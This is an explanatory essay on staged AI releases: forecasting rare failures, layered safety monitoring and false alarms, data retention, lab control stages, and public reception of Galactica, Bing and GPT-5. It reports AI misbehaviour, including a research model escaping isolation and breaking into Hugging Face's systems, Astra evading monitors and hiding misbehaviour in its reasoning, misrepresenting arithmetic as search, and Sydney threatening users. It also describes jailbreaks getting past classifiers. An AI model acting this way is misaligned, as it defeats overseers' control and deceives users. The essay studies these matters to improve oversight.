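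Expanding a random rollout from 1% to 50% of users produces 50 times as many failures, which helps when a failure is rare and the developer has seen too few cases. Pan, who writes about software engineering, goes too far in arguing that a team learns nothing from this kind of expansion because every random group contains the same mix of easy and hard tasks. But Pan is right about averages. If hard tasks are 5% of the total and the failure rate on them doubles from 20% to 40%, the overall rate rises by only one percentage point, which a busy team could easily dismiss as noise.

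The remedy is to measure hard tasks separately and to expand the release by difficulty, starting with easier tasks. For an agent, difficulty grows with the number of steps. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, a seven-step task succeeds about 70% of the time. Pan suggests giving the agent to all users immediately but limiting it to one tool per task for the first two days, three for the next three days and five for the next five days, then removing the limit.

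A company can treat sensitive subjects in the same way. OpenAI already moves some sensitive conversations to safer models. It could let everybody use a new model for recipes and spreadsheets while a better-tested model continued to answer people in distress. This would work only when the system recognised that someone was in distress, and people do not always say so.

The new model will eventually have to handle crisis conversations too, and a developer can prepare by testing it on many of them at once. If the model fails in 1 of every 100 crisis conversations, a test with 300 of them has a 95% chance of showing the failure. The company would need 300,000 ordinary conversations for the same chance. OpenAI runs a similar test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. The October 2025 model behaved as intended 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version.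 OpenAI picked conversations that were likely to go wrong, so these scores don't show how often the model fails in actual use. Experts also disagree about what a good answer is. The clinicians who rated such responses agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

A developer can also try to predict failures that its sample is too small to contain. A chatbot may answer the same request differently each time, so a request that it refuses once might still succeed on one attempt in 10,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Anthropic, measures this chance of success for every request in the sample and calls it the request's elicitation probability.

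The method then works like this:

1. Rank the requests by elicitation probability and keep the ten highest.
2. Measure how the worst probability grows as the number of requests grows.
3. Extend that trend to the number of requests expected after launch.

The trend is regular when each probability is written as a power of ten, so that one in a million is 10⁻⁶. Each time the number of requests rises tenfold, the exponent shrinks by about the same proportion. Suppose the worst of 100 requests succeeds one time in a million (exponent 6) and the worst of 1,000 succeeds one time in 10,000 (exponent 4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, so it should fall to about 2.7 for 10,000 requests and 1.8 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 requests would then succeed about one time in 60. Yet trying each of the 1,000 requests once would almost certainly have produced no failures.

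To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used small subsets to predict the worst request in much larger ones. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes, it was that close 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

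A factor of ten is still a wide margin, the difference between 500 and 5,000 cases a day. Most of these tests also measured the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole answers and correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst request would succeed on more than half of attempts. They did not test the method on later users who ask for different things from the people in the sample, so a trial with power users can be used to predict failures among more power users but not among teenagers.

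OpenAI has approached that problem by reusing the public's old conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with an earlier model, removed the model's last answer from each and had the new model write a replacement. They counted how often the replacements contained each of 20 kinds of bad behaviour. This method lets a developer see how a model responds to ordinary people's messages before the public uses it.

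OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the predicted rates were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5 across several GPT-5 models. For behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, built from requests that had caused trouble before, cover only some of these behaviours. For those, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual tests.

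The least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. On their main statistical measure, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were also no more accurate overall than assuming it would misbehave as often as the previous model. The simulation is most useful when a model's behavior has changed from its predecessor's, but a developer doesn't know beforehand whether it has.

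The approach depends on an earlier broad launch, because a company that has only served security firms has no ordinary conversations to replay. It also leaves out people who do not let OpenAI use their data, and it generates only the next answer, so it cannot show how a user and a new model influence each other over weeks. For an entirely new ability, such as paying for shopping, there are no past conversations to replay.

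OpenAI says that the simulation cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Even if each of the 500 million daily conversations contained only one message, a failure at that rate would happen 2,500 times a day. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling.

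*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) applies methods from statistical physics and computational chemistry, and points out that safety training makes bad answers rarer and therefore harder to observe before launch. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion by splitting a rare event into a series of more common ones. If an answer has to pass nine stages to become harmful, and one in ten of the answers that reach each stage passes it, the overall chance is one in a billion, but a tester can estimate each stage's pass rate from a few hundred samples. The method works only for outputs that someone has already thought of and specified.

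## How does safety monitoring change with the number and kind of users?

A developer can buy enough computers to check ten times as many conversations, but it can't easily hire ten times as many people to investigate what the computers flag. People can review every flagged conversation in a small launch, but in a very large one the developer has to leave most decisions to automated checks, which make mistakes.

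### The steps in order, and what each costs

The first protection is training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Refusing takes little extra computing, because the model has to write some reply anyway. However, the model also refuses to help some users with honest questions, and if it has ten times as many users, it will refuse about ten times as many of these questions.

Classifiers check the requests and answers in every conversation, so computing costs rise with use. Developers limit these costs by first running a check that needs little computing, then running a more demanding one only on what the first flags. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, describes how Anthropic and Google DeepMind both start with probes, which look for signs of misuse in a model's internal calculations, and then have a language model examine the suspicious cases.

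Running a language model only on the conversations a probe flags can be much cheaper than running it on all of them. Suppose the probe adds 0.1% to the cost of an answer and the language model adds 10%. If the probe flags 2% of conversations, the two together add 0.1% + 2% × 10% = 0.3%, instead of 10%. But the language model doesn't check what the probe misses. Google DeepMind found that known jailbreaks for hacking requests still worked more than 1% of the time with every method it tried.

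The next step is to look for patterns across one or more accounts, because some misuse is visible only when a reviewer reads many conversations together. OpenAI had a similar problem with a model its staff were using for long tasks. Each of the model's actions could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused that use and rebuilt its monitoring to follow entire sequences. Checking for patterns takes storage as well as computing, and it means keeping what people wrote.

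People investigate the cases that automated checks can't settle. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists other ways a problem can reach them, including employees, support tickets, regulators and the press. Investigators judge how serious the problem is, find its cause and extent, and contain the damage. Human investigation costs more per case than any other step, and its total cost depends on the number of alarms.

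Finally, the developer suspends an account or repairs the model. OpenAI may disable an offender's account, ban the same person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening more, according to *Our commitment to community safety*, The AI Brief's summary of a company post. The work of suspending people grows with the number of offenders, some of whom will appeal. A repair takes about the same work whether the model has 5,000 users or 500 million, so it is the only step that takes much less work per user as the product grows.

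### False alarms at two sizes of launch

Suppose one conversation in a million is serious misuse. A classifier catches 95% of these but wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, and a person needs five minutes to read each flagged conversation.

| Each day | Broad launch | Narrow launch |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 500 million | 100,000 |
| Cases of serious misuse | 500 | 0.1, or one every ten days |
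| Cases the classifier catches | 475 | About 0.1 |
| False alarms | About 500,000 | About 100 |
| Time needed to read every alarm | About 41,700 hours | About 8 hours |

The narrow launch needs one reviewer, while the broad launch needs more than 5,000. In both, only about one alarm in 1,050 is real. Starting small keeps the false alarms few enough for somebody to read them all, work out why the classifier made them, and improve it before more users arrive. But the reviewer will see a real case only about every ten days, and may have stopped paying close attention by then.

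The developer could let the classifier block conversations before a person reviews them. In the broad launch, this would interrupt half a million harmless conversations a day to stop 475 dangerous ones. That may be justified if the dangerous conversations involve requests for help with a nerve agent, but not if they involve spam.

A second automated check reduces the reviewers' load. If it keeps 90% of the real cases and only 1% of the false alarms, reviewers in the broad launch receive about 430 real cases and 5,000 false alarms a day. Fewer than 60 people can handle that volume, and about one alarm in 13 is now real. However, the second check also dismisses about 47 real cases a day that the first classifier caught.

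OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists several such layers for monitoring the company's internal use of its models: probes, a reviewer model, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation, and then people. An earlier version of the system produced a manageable number of alarms. Ellis (2026), in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, reported that it had analysed tens of millions of runs by the company's internal coding agents in five months. About 1,000 runs raised a moderate alarm that a person had to review, and many of those came from deliberate tests. None raised the most serious kind. If one run in 50,000 raised a moderate alarm, the same rate across 500 million conversations a day would produce 10,000 alarms a day.

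Reviewers also make mistakes, which matter more when most alarms are false. If they read all 500,000 false alarms and wrongly confirmed one in 1,000, the company would suspend 500 innocent people a day, slightly more than the number of real offenders.

Looking at all of an account's flags together can help far more than improving the classifier. If each user has 20 conversations a day, 500 million daily conversations come from 25 million accounts. An innocent account has about a 1.1 in a million chance of getting three or more false flags in a day, so this would happen to only about 28 of them. A user with five dangerous conversations that day would get at least three flags more than 99% of the time.

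False alarms don't fall on people at random, which is a problem for monitoring that looks for accounts with repeated flags. A teacher who runs a computer security course may set off the classifier every day, so many of those accounts will belong to people like that. This method also misses anyone who needs only one dangerous answer.

### Studying millions of conversations without reading them

Classifiers find only what somebody has told them to look for. To learn what else people do with Claude, Anthropic built Clio, a system it described in December 2024. Clio works from the bottom up:

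1. A model summarises each conversation and notes features such as its topic and language, leaving out names and other identifying details.
2. The system groups similar summaries.
3. A model writes a title and description for each group, again without private details, and Clio drops any group with too few people or conversations in it.
4. Clio arranges the groups under broader headings, which analysts can browse without opening a conversation.

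In a test on nearly 20,000 invented conversations, Clio recovered the right categories about 94% of the time. In real use, it found a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to produce text meant to raise websites in search results. The pattern broke Anthropic's rules, although no single conversation did. Clio also helped Anthropic discover that its classifiers had wrongly flagged people who uploaded their own CVs and people who played fantasy role-playing games.

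Clio drops small groups of conversations to protect privacy, but this also hides rare events. If one conversation in a million involved serious misuse, a sample of a million would contain about one case, which Clio would drop. Clio is therefore good at spotting a new habit shared by thousands of people but not at finding one person planning an attack. It also relies on a model to summarise conversations, so if the model consistently misunderstood them in the same way, Clio could report a convincing group that doesn't exist. Acting on a worrying group requires looking at particular accounts, which removes some of the privacy that Clio gave those users.

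Clio is useful only with a large and varied user base. If the only users are a few dozen vetted organisations, a group big enough to protect individuals' privacy might consist entirely of one company's employees, and the group's description could reveal what that company is working on.

### What vetting adds

A developer that has vetted its users knows who sent a flagged request, what they said they would use the model for, and whom to call. If an anonymous account asks for attack code, an investigator has little information about why, but if the request comes from a security firm with permission to test a bank's website, a phone call to the firm may settle whether the request is legitimate. Suspension also works better, because a company can't open a new account under another name as easily as a person with a second email address can.

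Investigators need this extra information because experts set off more alarms. A security tester's daily work looks a lot like an attack. If the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of 100,000 daily conversations with such testers, it would raise 5,000 false alarms a day instead of 100, even though these users are probably less likely than the public to mean harm. A developer can use each firm's stated purpose to decide which alarms to ignore. It can also switch off some classifiers for vetted users, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, but it then depends more on having chosen the right people.

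Even after vetting users, a developer cannot be sure who is using an account. Anthropic reported in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) that some of the misuse it had seen involved login details stolen from business customers, and that such theft was hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. A thief who gets into a trusted account also gets any extra freedom the developer has given it.

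### What developers may store and read

A developer can often examine the least of what its best-known customers do with the model. Banks, hospitals and law firms have duties of confidentiality, and many have zero-data-retention agreements, under which the developer does not keep their requests or the model's answers. People on free and cheap plans rarely have the bargaining power to get such terms.

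On 9 June 2026, the day it released Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping customers' prompts to its strongest models, the Mythos class, and the models' responses for 30 days on every platform. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that the change affected organisations with zero-retention arrangements. It did not affect people on the Free, Pro and Max plans, whose conversations Anthropic already kept for safety purposes.

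In August OpenAI took the opposite position, promising in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that eligible API customers could keep zero data retention. It noted that some recent launches of frontier models had required customers to give it up. OpenAI also admitted that its existing checks for these customers looked at each interaction separately and could miss a danger that became clear only across several.

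OpenAI's answer was Private Safety Processing, which it was then testing with early customers and planned to start rolling out in September. The customer keeps the content on its own systems, or OpenAI stores it encrypted and the customer holds the keys. Automated checks look for patterns across related interactions and send OpenAI only the type and severity of a suspected problem. Even then, OpenAI's staff cannot read the content unless the customer shares it. As before, the one exception is that OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, because the law requires it to report such material.

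Two weeks later Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which stores the data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. Anthropic promised eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the system was ready, so the June rule lapsed for them before its replacement was available. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on 23 November that business customers could now keep requests and answers on their own servers. Competition from OpenAI may have hurried the change but was probably not the only cause, since Anthropic had developed the system with more than 100 customers.

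These systems keep the automated steps of monitoring but leave much of the human investigation to the customer. That works well when a thief has stolen an employee's password, because the customer wants to catch the thief and can read the conversations, but it works badly when the customer is misusing the model. OpenAI would then have to decide whether to suspend a company based only on a category and a severity score, without reading the conversations. The false-alarm figures above show how risky that would be if the score came from a single flagged conversation, so checks across many interactions matter even more for these customers than for the public.

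### OpenAI's three stages

Monitoring begins long before a model has customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, staff use and external release. A model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before it moves to the next stage. The table draws on a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

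| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections | Checks that belong to the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment with no live internet access | Isolation and monitoring | Constant attempts by OpenAI's strongest models to break the isolation; monitoring of all the model's work |
| Staff use | The internet, OpenAI's Slack messages, source code and internal systems | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring | Tests of alignment, and of how easily monitors can follow the model's reasoning, before staff get it; review of risky actions by coding agents |
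| External release | Whatever customers connect it to | Alignment, classifiers and investigation afterwards | Wider safety tests and a system card; outside testing of the most capable models; searches for misuse across accounts |

OpenAI relies on isolation during research because it does not yet trust training alone to prevent harm. It tightened its isolation rules after a research model escaped during a cybersecurity test in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

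In a smaller incident on 20 September, a research model gained limited internet access. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. It now stops research work automatically when a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, and a central control can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Automatic stops are practical at this stage because a false alarm delays a researcher but does not interrupt a customer.

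Staff use is a narrow launch to people the company knows well. OpenAI sets up the classifiers against hacking and biological weapons as it will for the public, and monitors all of the model's reasoning, particularly for leaks of confidential information. Before release, it reviews the alarms from this period to see whether the model's behaviour has changed. Staff use is a good test of whether a model oversteps its instructions, but a much weaker test of protection against criminals, since few employees are trying to cause harm.

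After release, OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to look for people involved in cyberattacks, biological weapons or distillation (training one model on another's answers). They can combine evidence from several accounts. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI also counts its trusted-access schemes among its protections, because they limit how many people can use the most dangerous abilities.

### How OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra

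OpenAI used most of these steps at once when it launched Astra in September 2026. In jailbreak tests for hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, but the tests probably favor Astra somewhat. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that its fixed jailbreak tests use prompts designed to beat earlier models, so low scores for those models are expected. The tests also leave out the classifiers that protect the public version, so they don't show how often a real attacker would succeed.

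Even with an 8.5% failure rate, refusals are not enough on their own. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. But repeated attempts leave a record, and OpenAI uses such signals to treat accounts differently. Astra refuses a broader range of hacking requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk, and monitoring covers more context for high-risk users. A false alarm does less damage than it would if it led to suspension, because an innocent user loses some help with security questions but keeps the account.

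OpenAI runs its monitors for unauthorised actions on all outside use in which Astra works with tools, "with significant compute cost". Because an honest user's agent can misbehave too, the company can't limit monitoring to suspicious accounts, so the cost rises with the number of tasks.

In OpenAI's tests, monitors had less misbehaviour to flag in Astra than in its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. In another test, based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol without its usual safeguards tried to get into off-limits systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that an absence of failures in such tests does not prove the model is reliable elsewhere.

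The warning matters because Astra's reasoning is also harder to monitor. It is less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehaviour, and Astra sometimes avoided detection in tests when OpenAI told it to. Fewer flags could therefore mean better behaviour, less visible misbehaviour, or both. The test with off-limits systems is better evidence of improvement because it was based on the model's actions.

OpenAI said before the launch that the checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work, tasks with no obvious connection to security, and long-running tasks. Long tasks are affected most because the monitor has more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly stopped one step in 1,000, it would interrupt about 1% of ten-step tasks and 18% of 200-step tasks. OpenAI has not published the rate of wrongful stops for Astra.

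When the monitor stops a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue. Through the API, the task ends, and OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns developers that there is no general way to resume it. The monitor runs alongside the model without approving each action beforehand, so an agent may have deleted a file or sent a message before the monitor stops it. Coverage also depends on how a customer's program connects to the model. Some requests only trigger an alert, and the system does not cover one interface, though other safety checks still apply there.

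An alert includes a category of concern but no transcript or full explanation. For customers with zero data retention, it may give no reason, so they have to check their own records to see what the agent was doing when it stopped.

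## How does the choice of first users affect public reception?

A model's first users are also the first to describe it to the public. Their opinion of it depends partly on what they want to use it for and partly on what the company led them to expect.

### Galactica and ChatGPT

In November 2022, two companies launched language models two weeks apart that shared a serious fault but got opposite receptions. The first was Meta's Galactica, a model for scientists, trained on 48 million papers as well as textbooks and encyclopedias. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) reported in *Galactica* that the model beat GPT-3 at recalling technical equations, 68.2% to 49.0%. They expected such models to become "the next interface for how humans access scientific knowledge". Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, tweeted that Galactica would turn a typed prompt into a paper "with relevant references,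 formulas, and everything".

Scientists who tried Meta's Galactica were appalled. MIT Technology Review's *Why Meta’s latest large language model only survived three days online* (2022) describes researchers posting its mistakes within hours of the launch on 15 November. Galactica invented papers, sometimes crediting them to real people, and wrote encyclopedia articles about the history of bears in space. In The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, academics describe asking it about their own fields and getting the right buzzwords with the wrong details. Meta took the demo down after three days. Gizmodo reported that a spokesperson said Galactica was "not a source of truth".

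ChatGPT also produced false information. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* reported that a user got it to write about the health benefits of crushed glass on its first day. Galactica had produced a fake study on the benefits of eating crushed glass. According to The Decoder, LeCun later argued that Galactica generated less false information than ChatGPT.

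| | Galactica | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Intended audience | Scientists and students | Anyone |
| What the company offered | Summaries of papers, encyclopedia articles, scientific code | A conversation |
| Label | Research demo, with four warnings about made-up answers | Free research preview, with a list of known faults |
| What happened | Meta withdrew it after three days | It had a million users within five days |

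The audience and the companies' claims explain more of the difference in reception than the warnings do, since both models came with warnings. Meta offered Galactica to the people best able to catch its errors, for work in which an invented reference is a serious offence. Someone who asked ChatGPT for a poem had no references to check. The first limitation OpenAI listed for ChatGPT was that it sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", so users who noticed such answers were seeing what the company had told them to expect.

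Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president of AI research, gave a similar explanation a year later in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica, the doomed model*. "The gap between the expectation, and where the research was, was too big," she said. She also called the release low-key, which seems inconsistent with LeCun's tweets.

OpenAI had prepared ChatGPT better than Galactica's makers had prepared their model, which complicates the comparison. OpenAI had used human feedback to train ChatGPT to refuse some requests. Willison (2023) quotes one of Galactica's makers, who said that an overstretched team of eight had released a "base model without checks". The team had hoped to learn what scientific questions people would ask, but journalists asked about other subjects, and the team had given them a "free goal".

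The episode also influenced who got Meta's next model. In February 2023 Meta gave Llama only to researchers who filled in a form. Asked why, LeCun said that the last time Meta had made a model available to everyone, people "threw vitriol at our face". Somebody leaked Llama's weights within about a week, so the form gave Meta little lasting control over who used the model. But it let the company present Llama to an audience that knew what a research model was.

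### Bing's waiting list

Microsoft began with a limited audience when it added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, on 7 February 2023. Microsoft (2023) announced a preview with a waiting list and said that the underlying model was more powerful than ChatGPT. Search Engine Land's *Over one million people signed up to try the new AI-powered Bing* reported that more than a million people joined the list in 48 hours. People could move up the list by making Bing and Microsoft's browser their defaults and installing the Bing app, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft explains why you don't have the new Bing with ChatGPT yet*. The list therefore favoured enthusiasts. Microsoft also gave reporters access.

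Axios' *Tech gurus call AI frightening, mind-blowing* (2023) noted that only a small group of testers could use Microsoft's Bing chatbot when reporters began publishing their unsettling conversations with it. One of these testers was Kevin Roose, the *New York Times* columnist, who at first wrote that Bing had replaced Google as his favourite search engine. He changed his mind a week later in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023). The chatbot had called itself Sydney, declared its love for him and claimed that he was not happily married. Roose admitted that he had tried to push it out of its comfort zone, according to Fortune (2023), but the *Times* put the exchange on its front page. GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023) reported that the chatbot had compared another technology reporter to Hitler, Pol Pot and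 Stalin.

In *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, which covered the same week, Microsoft reported that it had testers in 169 countries and that 71% of the feedback on the chatbot's answers was a thumbs up. It acknowledged that in chats of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or slip into a tone its designers hadn't intended. Microsoft thought most people would never see this because it took a lot of prompting, although a few sessions had lasted two hours. People were also chatting with Bing for entertainment, which Microsoft had not fully foreseen.

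The good ratings are consistent with the bad headlines because only about 1% of chats ran to 50 or more messages. Even if users had given every one of those a thumbs down, the approval rate would have fallen by at most about one percentage point. Microsoft therefore could not have detected a fault confined to the longest chats from ratings averaged over all chats.

Microsoft responded by limiting people to 5 exchanges per session and 50 a day (*The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*). After users complained, it raised the limits to 6 and 60, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. In April, Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) called the fault "conversational drift" and defended the waiting list as a way to find out how people use and misuse a product before more of them get it. By that measure the preview worked, because Microsoft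 discovered the fault and crudely contained it while most of Bing's users were still waiting.

### Does a small audience keep failures quiet?

Microsoft was embarrassed despite its waiting list, because publicity depends much more on who the early users are than on how many there are. Suppose 200 reporters get early access, each has 20 conversations, and 1 conversation in 100 is strange enough to write about. They will have material for about 40 stories, whether the preview includes 10,000 other people or 10 million.

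Google sold early versions of Glass, a computer built into a pair of spectacles, to a group of "Explorers" that included technology reporters and gadget evangelists. Geier (2015) reported that Astro Teller, who ran the division responsible, still thought the programme was a great decision, but said that Google had "allowed, and sometimes even encouraged, too much attention" to it.

A trial with no reporters can get little publicity, as Microsoft's earlier tests did. Microsoft had been testing versions of its Sydney chatbot in India since late 2020. On 23 November 2022, a user named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot had called her "irrelevant and doomed" and told her nobody would believe her if she reported it. Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, noted that *Fortune* could not confirm the replies were authentic, but they closely resemble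 what reporters saw three months later.

Nobody at Microsoft seems to have acted on the complaint. The customer service representative who answered on the forum asked whether it was a Bing issue. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, later tweeted that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type", according to Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney*. He then acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

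Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That may be true, but Microsoft had already tested the chatbot outside the lab in the Indian trial, and a user had told the company what was wrong. The failure got so little attention during that trial that Microsoft missed it too. Having reporters find failures is unpleasant for a company, but it does read what they write.

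A company that wants a quiet trial therefore has to read complaints more carefully than one that launches in public. It can also ask its testers to keep what they see confidential, but outsiders then have to rely on the company's account of the trial. Microsoft did not initially disclose that it had tested the chatbot in India, and the forum post looked much worse when somebody else found it.

### The launch of GPT-5

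OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 to all users of ChatGPT, including free ones, when about 700 million people used it each week. It changed three things for them at once:

- **A new model.** GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the one most people talked to.
- **Automatic choice.** Users had previously picked a model from a menu. A program called a router now decided whether a quick model or a slower reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, should handle each request.
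- **No way back.** OpenAI removed the older models from ChatGPT accounts without notice. Willison (2025) recorded how it reassigned old conversations: those with GPT-4o reopened in GPT-5, and those with the reasoning model o3 reopened in GPT-5-Thinking.

Complaints filled ChatGPT's forum on Reddit almost immediately. Some came from people whose work routines had broken and who suspected that the router was sending their questions to cheaper, weaker models. Lewis (2025) recounts in *How OpenAI Alienated Its Best Users With ChatGPT-5* that Altman said the router had failed on launch day and made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". ChatGPT Plus subscribers were also angry about tighter usage limits.

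Other people missed GPT-4o itself. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a post with 10,000 upvotes whose author said the model had helped with anxiety and depression and had a warmth that "felt... human". OpenAI had had to correct GPT-4o for flattery that April, so some of what people missed may have been bad for them.

OpenAI gave way within days. Altman first promised on Reddit to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and monitor how much they used it. By 12 August, all paying users had it in their menus again, though free users did not, and OpenAI had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. OpenAI also added Auto, Fast and Thinking settings, agreed to show which model was answering, and raised paying users' limit on reasoning to 3,000 messages a week.

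OpenAI's executives said the mistake came from not foreseeing how attached users were to GPT-4o. In *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Heath that not continuing to offer GPT-4o, at least for a while, "was a miss", and that he was surprised by how attached people were to it. In the same interview, which Futurism's *What Obsession?* also quotes, he said Reddit comments showed "how polarized users can be", since some loved GPT-4o and others felt just as strongly that GPT-5 was better.

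Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* reports that Altman told reporters OpenAI had "definitely screwed some things up". The company had assumed that almost everyone would be happy with a better model. Altman said only "a very small percentage" of people had intense relationships with a particular model, but one user in a thousand would have been 700,000 people, easily enough to fill an online forum with posts.

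If OpenAI had first previewed the new model with a smaller group, it might have discovered the faulty router, since power users would have noticed quickly when a hard question got a shallow answer. The preview would have been much less likely to reveal users' attachment to GPT-4o. People trying a new model while the old one is still in the menu haven't lost anything, so they have no reason to protest.

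OpenAI needed to remove GPT-4o in stages. It could have given everybody GPT-5, left GPT-4o in the menu, and then hidden GPT-4o from a random 1% of users for a week to see how many asked for it back. That would still have upset some of the 7 million people in that group, but OpenAI could have restored the model for them before removing it for anyone else.

The reactions of two other groups support this reading. Developers who used the API had not lost their old models as ChatGPT users had, and OpenAI's API revenue roughly doubled in the 48 hours after the launch, according to Altman. The increase suggests that developers welcomed the model itself, though revenue is a poor measure of affection. Anthropic had announced in May that it would retire three Claude 3 models, and it shut them off two months later. About 200 people held a mock funeral in a San Francisco warehouse. The reaction was calmer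 partly because Claude had far fewer users than ChatGPT, but those users had also had time to prepare.

Even after giving people a choice, OpenAI faced another strong reaction from users later in 2025, when it began testing a system that moved individual sensitive or emotional messages from GPT-4o to a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5. Turley had to explain the switching in public (Willison, 2025). If a company considers the old model less safe for people in distress, it can't simply let everyone keep it, even if users are attached to it.

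### People who see only the weaker version

The GPT-5 launch also produced the best data so far on how few people use a chatbot's strongest abilities. Dataconomy's *OpenAI now gives all GPT-5 users more reasoning power* (2025) reports figures Altman gave on 10 August 2025 for the share of users who used reasoning models each day, before and after the launch.

| | Before GPT-5 | Just after |
|---|---|---|
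| Free users | Less than 1% | 7% |
| Plus subscribers | 7% | 24% |

The share of users who had ever tried a reasoning model must be higher than these daily figures, though people often repeat them as if they measured that. Suppose exactly 1% of free users used one each day. After a month, the share who had tried one would be 1% if they were the same people every day, or 1 − 0.99³⁰, about 26%, if they were picked at random each day. For Plus subscribers, the same calculation gives a range of 7% to 89%. The true shares are probably nearer the low end of each range, because people who find a feature useful tend to return to it.

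On a typical day, 93% of the people who paid for ChatGPT Plus did not use the best reasoning it offered, although they only had to open a menu to select it. Willison (2025) observed that the figures show how few people used that menu to switch from GPT-4o. Narrow launches therefore explain only part of the gap between what a chatbot can do and what people see it do, and much of the gap comes from default settings.

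Fast Company's *You're using ChatGPT all wrong* (2025) argued that this helps explain why OpenAI's excitement about GPT-5 met a muted response. People who had never used a reasoning model should have found GPT-5 a bigger improvement than anyone else did, which makes the argument somewhat odd, but they would have noticed only if they asked it something hard. The people who did ask hard questions had mostly used o3 already, and for them GPT-5 was a smaller step with less control.

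The router that angered power users was also a way to narrow the gap. Within about three days of the launch, the share of free users who used reasoning each day had risen at least sevenfold. Altman did not say how much of this came from the router and how much from curiosity about a new product, but few free users had sought reasoning out before. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) suggested that the router might still be the future of AI. Wider use of reasoning takes more computing power, and Altman warned that higher limits would force OpenAI to make trade-offs between ChatGPT and the API and between existing users and new ones.

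Narrow launches widen the gap between the AI that most people use and the strongest models, and a router can't fix this. By December 2026 free users had GPT-6 Luna, subscribers worked with Astra, and only vetted users had Mythos. Someone who knows AI from a free chatbot judges it by a lighter model, usually on easy questions, and may reasonably wonder why it gets so much attention. They are right about the product they use but likely to be wrong about what a criminal could do with a stronger one, or how soon an employer might give part of their job to an agent.

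Heavy users may overrate how much a model would help a beginner, because the people it failed have often stopped using it.

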